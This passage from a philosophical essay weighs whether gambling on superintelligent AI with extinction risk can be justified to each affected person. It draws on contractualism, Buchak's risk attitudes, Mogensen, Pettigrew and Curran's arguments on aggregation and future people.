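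Superintelligence is more like an operation that a surgeon can perform only on the whole ward at once. Going ahead imposes the risk on patients who refuse it, while letting them block it leaves the others to die of their disease. A forum commenter complained that Bostrom's analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom denied this, saying that the calculation can inform the choice no matter who ought to make it. That is fair, but it means the analogy covers only the medical advice, and a separate argument is needed to justify operating on patients who refuse.

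People also differ in how urgently they need the operation. Everyone has a "condition that will otherwise prove fatal" in the sense that everyone will die. The comparison with urgent surgery is apt for an 85-year-old with heart failure. But a healthy child may have more than 70 years left, and is more like a patient whose operation can safely wait until surgeons get better at it. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but normally only for the child's own good, and the best date for the child may be decades later than the best date for the grandparents.

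Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, the difficulty that holdouts caused for Nozick. He instead proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This would be much better than leaving the decision to a few companies. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

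But 60% of the patients on a ward can't consent for the other 40%. A vote might give a government the authority to decide, as it does for taxes and speed limits, but it wouldn't make the decision good for each person, and the losers still wouldn't have consented the way a patient does. The majority would still need to show that it isn't simply trading the minority's lives for its own benefit. Guaranteeing everyone access to the new treatments could make this easier to show, because some people would no longer be net losers.

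Society could also spend money to reduce the risk before taking it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on making AI less dangerous, even if the interests of future generations are given no weight. Anyone who argues that gambling on AI is in everybody's interest should therefore also explain why people have to take the gamble before anyone has made that investment.

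## When everyone may die together: extinction risk and future people

The separateness objection concerns people who lose so that others can gain. When an all-or-nothing gamble fails, nobody gains, because everyone dies, including whoever built the technology and whoever hoped to profit from it. When it succeeds and the gains reach everybody, everybody is better off, so nobody has lost for the sake of others.

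This is why even the strict *ex post* view, which forbids the shared-risk product, permits the all-or-nothing one. The rule of deciding as one would with full information doesn't forbid it either, because someone who knew the gamble would succeed would take it, and someone who knew it would fail would not. The gamble could still be a bad one. If it offered a slightly longer life at a 50% risk of death, everyone could refuse it, but only for the reason a patient could refuse a reckless operation, and not because some would die so that others could be cured.

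All this assumes that the benefits and the disaster come at the same time. Suppose a technology improves medicine immediately and kills everybody thirty years later. An old person with five years left might get fifteen instead and die before the disaster. A child with seventy years left gets only thirty. The old person has gained ten years and the child has lost forty, so the objection applies again, even though the disaster kills everyone alive at the time.

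People who would gain little from success also have a complaint. A monk who wants nothing that the technology offers, for example, will live as before if the gamble succeeds and die along with everyone else if it fails. Nobody gains at the monk's expense in either outcome, yet the monk is a net loser *ex ante*, like the Amish farmer under the flight path. An *ex post* contractualist will struggle to explain what is wrong here, since the monk ends up no worse off than the people who wanted to gamble. Any compensation would also have to be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it after extinction.

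### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Estimates of "existential risk" often cover more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines such a risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which could happen without killing everyone. He puts the chance of this from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century. Johannes Kattan, writing in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), wants researchers to study extinction separately, and notes that some of Ord's figures might be lower if they covered only extinction. Kattan thinks nuclear war, the main example, is unlikely to end the human species. A Russian strike might directly kill between 30 million and over 100 million people in the United States, but South America, Africa and Australia might escape direct attack.

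The separateness objection also depends heavily on whether anyone survives. Compare a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people with a certainty that it kills 80 million and gives everyone else a much longer life. The expected deaths are equal, but in the second case 7.9 billion survivors benefit from something that killed other people. If nobody could have predicted who would die, the two cases differ only *ex post*. If the 80 million live in countries that can't afford protection, they are net losers *ex ante* as well, and the objection applies in full. A single figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show whether the objection applies.

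Strangely, this implies that a developer could avoid the complaint about survivors by making sure that any failure killed everybody. But that would be worse for the people who would otherwise have survived and better for no one, so it can't be an improvement. Although the all-or-nothing gamble avoids one objection, its defenders still have to show that it is worth taking.

### Different attitudes to the same gamble

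People can agree about the odds and the prize and still disagree about whether to gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory on which they may all be rational, and Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines what it implies when we choose for others. If a gamble gives someone X years of life with probability p and otherwise kills them at once, its value to them on Buchak's theory is r(p) × X, where r is a function representing their attitude to risk. For someone neutral about risk, r(p) is p, while for a more cautious person it might be p².

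This is enough to reverse the verdict on the all-or-nothing product. The cautious person squares the 0.99999 chance of survival to get about 0.99998. They therefore treat the 1 in 100,000 risk as if it were 1 in 50,000, and count a loss of seven hours against a gain of five. The disagreement is wider with larger risks. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution, which makes r(½) equal to 1/6. To accept a 50% risk of death, a neutral person with 40 years left would want more than 80 years from success, and someone at Buchak's limit would want more than 240.

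If we don't know a person's attitude, Buchak thinks we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as anyone reasonably could be, so that they can't reject our choice as too risky. Mogensen connects this with the wrong in paternalism. Someone who acts for your sake but follows their own taste for risk doesn't treat your will as authoritative. A developer who admits that your caution is reasonable can't even claim, as a typical paternalist does, to know better than you.

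Buchak's principle covers choices for one person, and an extinction gamble is a choice for everybody. Richard Pettigrew proposes merging people's attitudes into one, with extra weight for the cautious, and applying the result to their total welfare. Mogensen objects with a lottery of 100 tickets, in which Afryea and Beom-seok have the same cautious attitude:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble E | Gamble F |
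|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |
| 90–99 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m |
| 100 | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same two amounts, though who gets which may differ. Pettigrew's method therefore ranks them equally. But Afryea prefers F, which guarantees a million dollars. Beom-seok also prefers F, which offers a 10% chance of five million instead of an 11% chance of one million. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to the people affected only our attitude to risk, not the choice itself. Mogensen points out that E and F would tie under *any* shared attitude, so this justification doesn't depend on what these two people want.

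Mogensen has the stronger argument here. Pettigrew's method adds the two people's fortunes together before considering risk, so it leaves out what each of them is risking, much as Rawls's spectator does. A defender of an AI gamble should instead ask whether it is good for each person by that person's own standards. Where people disagree, though, the problem is the same as with an operation on the whole ward. Under Buchak's default, a developer who hasn't consulted anyone should be cautious, but the default doesn't settle who should prevail when everyone has been consulted and they disagree.

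### People who may never exist

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Contractualists find it hard to count the loss of future people as part of what makes extinction wrong. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or early death to existing people, and cause them psychological harm. Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People can reasonably reject a principle only on their own behalf, and someone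 who never exists cannot have an objection. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore wrong eight billion people very seriously, but the loss of later generations would not add to the wrong. If everyone freely decided not to have children, extinction might wrong nobody.

The same problem limits how far respect for attitudes to risk can guide decisions about the far future. Pettigrew argued that such respect might lead us to favour human extinction. Humanity's survival is a gamble, since the future could go terribly wrong, and in a simple model a sufficiently cautious total utilitarian should prefer voluntary extinction. Mogensen replies that we can't say how good a gamble is *for* someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, because in the others they have no level of welfare, not even zero.

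One could instead work out how each possible population can expect to fare if it exists, and then combine the results. Mogensen shows that this method can give badly wrong answers. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living to a single outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers a gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk may be largely irrelevant to choices about the long-run future.

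### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that even if future people do have complaints, these would usually be too weak to matter much. Longtermists think we have compelling reason to improve the far future because so many people may live in it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill conservatively estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 100 million lives, far more than anyone could save by paying for medical treatment.

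Curran tests this reasoning on a smaller case. Arthur, a philanthropist, can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI security research in a country of 100 million people, where there is a one-in-a-million risk that AI will kill the whole population. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, so a utilitarian would fund it.

But if each person has forty years left, halving the risk gives them only about ten more minutes of expected life. A patient would gain all forty years. Anyone who compares individuals' prospects must therefore choose to help the patients.

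Curran thinks limited aggregation doesn't help the research either. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing would expose him to a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Most of us think he must cross. If a person may not put avoiding a tiny risk ahead of somebody's life, then by Voorhoeve's test a complaint about such a risk isn't relevant to a complaint about death, and we can't add up 100 million complaints about tiny risks.

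The *ex post* view would favour the research if the risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect about 50 more people to die without it. But here either 100 million people die or nobody does, and there is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints almost to nothing.

In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of an earlier version of Curran's paper, Richard Chappell questioned this step. He asked why unrealised probabilities should create *ex post* complaints if either everyone dies or no one does. The reply was that the view has to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Without discounting, we couldn't cure a stranger's migraine if doing so gave a bystander a 1 in 100 billion chance of death. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested deciding which complaints are relevant first and discounting them afterwards,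 so that the 100 million possible deaths would count. Curran replies that this would forbid a time-saving flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however small the danger.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses similar reasoning to recommend proven ways of helping the world's poorest people, such as malaria nets, over reducing extinction risk. It allows that possible people might have a claim to come into existence, but argues that any particular one is so unlikely to exist that the claim would be tiny. In practice, this differs little from Finneron-Burns's view that they have no such claim.

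Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral limits give way when the stakes are high enough, as when we may lie to a murderer to save ten people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, traces the conflict to this principle and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against limits on aggregation than to accommodate them. This advice seems right, because each of the ten people would lose a whole life if we told the truth, whereas the stakes in Arthur's choice are high only if we add up 100 million tiny chances, which opponents of aggregation refuse to do.

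### Should a city prepare for its volcano?

Curran's argument may be better evidence against these moral views than against longtermism. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save Donald, a patient in another city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet the contractualist reasoning favours saving Donald, which Curran admits is very hard to accept.

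One reply is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention. If a government protected 10,000 such cities from independent volcanoes, it would have a better than 99% chance of preventing at least one disaster, and could defend the programme by appealing to the people it expected to save. It would need about ten million projects like Arthur's to be equally confident. Curran objects that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives looks worthwhile, although even a large discounted complaint is still weaker than Donald's. He also objects that a useless project could pass the test merely by being added to a successful programme.

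Another reply depends on why the chance of saving anyone is small. Evacuation plans reliably save lives if the volcano erupts, and over a long enough period an eruption becomes likely. With the far future, we often don't know whether our efforts would work even if the danger arose. For AI, this distinction would favour safeguards we have good reason to think would work, rather than more speculative research. But this reply doesn't justify protecting the city if the volcano is dangerous only this year, and it would be odd to refuse to protect ten million people for that reason.

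Curran's argument also applies much less to developers than to donors. Arthur can change the risk by only one in two million. A company or government deciding whether to launch a dangerous system might change it by several percentage points. If the launch carries a 10% risk of killing everybody, a person with forty years left loses four expected years, and a child with seventy years left loses seven. Both have serious complaints against the launch, while the people who favor it may be asking only for convenience or a higher income.

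### Which side loses more

In an all-or-nothing gamble, refusing to add up benefits and harms across people can weaken the case against AI much more than the case for it. It prevents opponents from appealing to trillions of future lives, and defenders from appealing to the combined gains of billions of people.

Suppose that a successful launch now would give each of the eight billion people alive another 1,360 years, roughly as in Bostrom's simplest model. Waiting a century would reduce the extinction risk by one percentage point, but everyone alive today would die before the launch. They would lose about 11 trillion years of life in total. If 100 trillion people will be born later and each would live for 80 years, the lower risk adds an expected 80 trillion years. Waiting therefore gives more expected years of life overall, and would do so for any reduction in risk above about 0.14 percentage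 points.

Comparing individuals instead favors not waiting. Each living person would lose 1,360 years if we wait. Each future person, if we grant them a complaint, would lose 1% of 80 years, or less than ten months, if we don't. The living therefore have a much stronger complaint, however many future people there are. The defender has given up very little, because the argument from each person's prospects never relied on adding up benefits across people.

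An opponent who refuses to add up benefits and harms across people therefore has to rely mainly on the complaints of people alive today. Those complaints can be decisive if the benefit is modest, or if most of these people could still enjoy it after a safer launch. They can also include the distress of expecting humanity to end. But they don't justify giving up an enormous benefit to everyone alive for a slightly better chance that humanity survives.

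The opponent could also say that extinction would be terrible even if nobody had a complaint about the lost future. Scanlon, as quoted by Mogensen, leaves room for this view by saying that what we owe to each other is only a part of morality. The view may well best explain Parfit's judgement about the two wars. But it also lets defenders of AI claim the same sort of value for the civilisation they hope to build.
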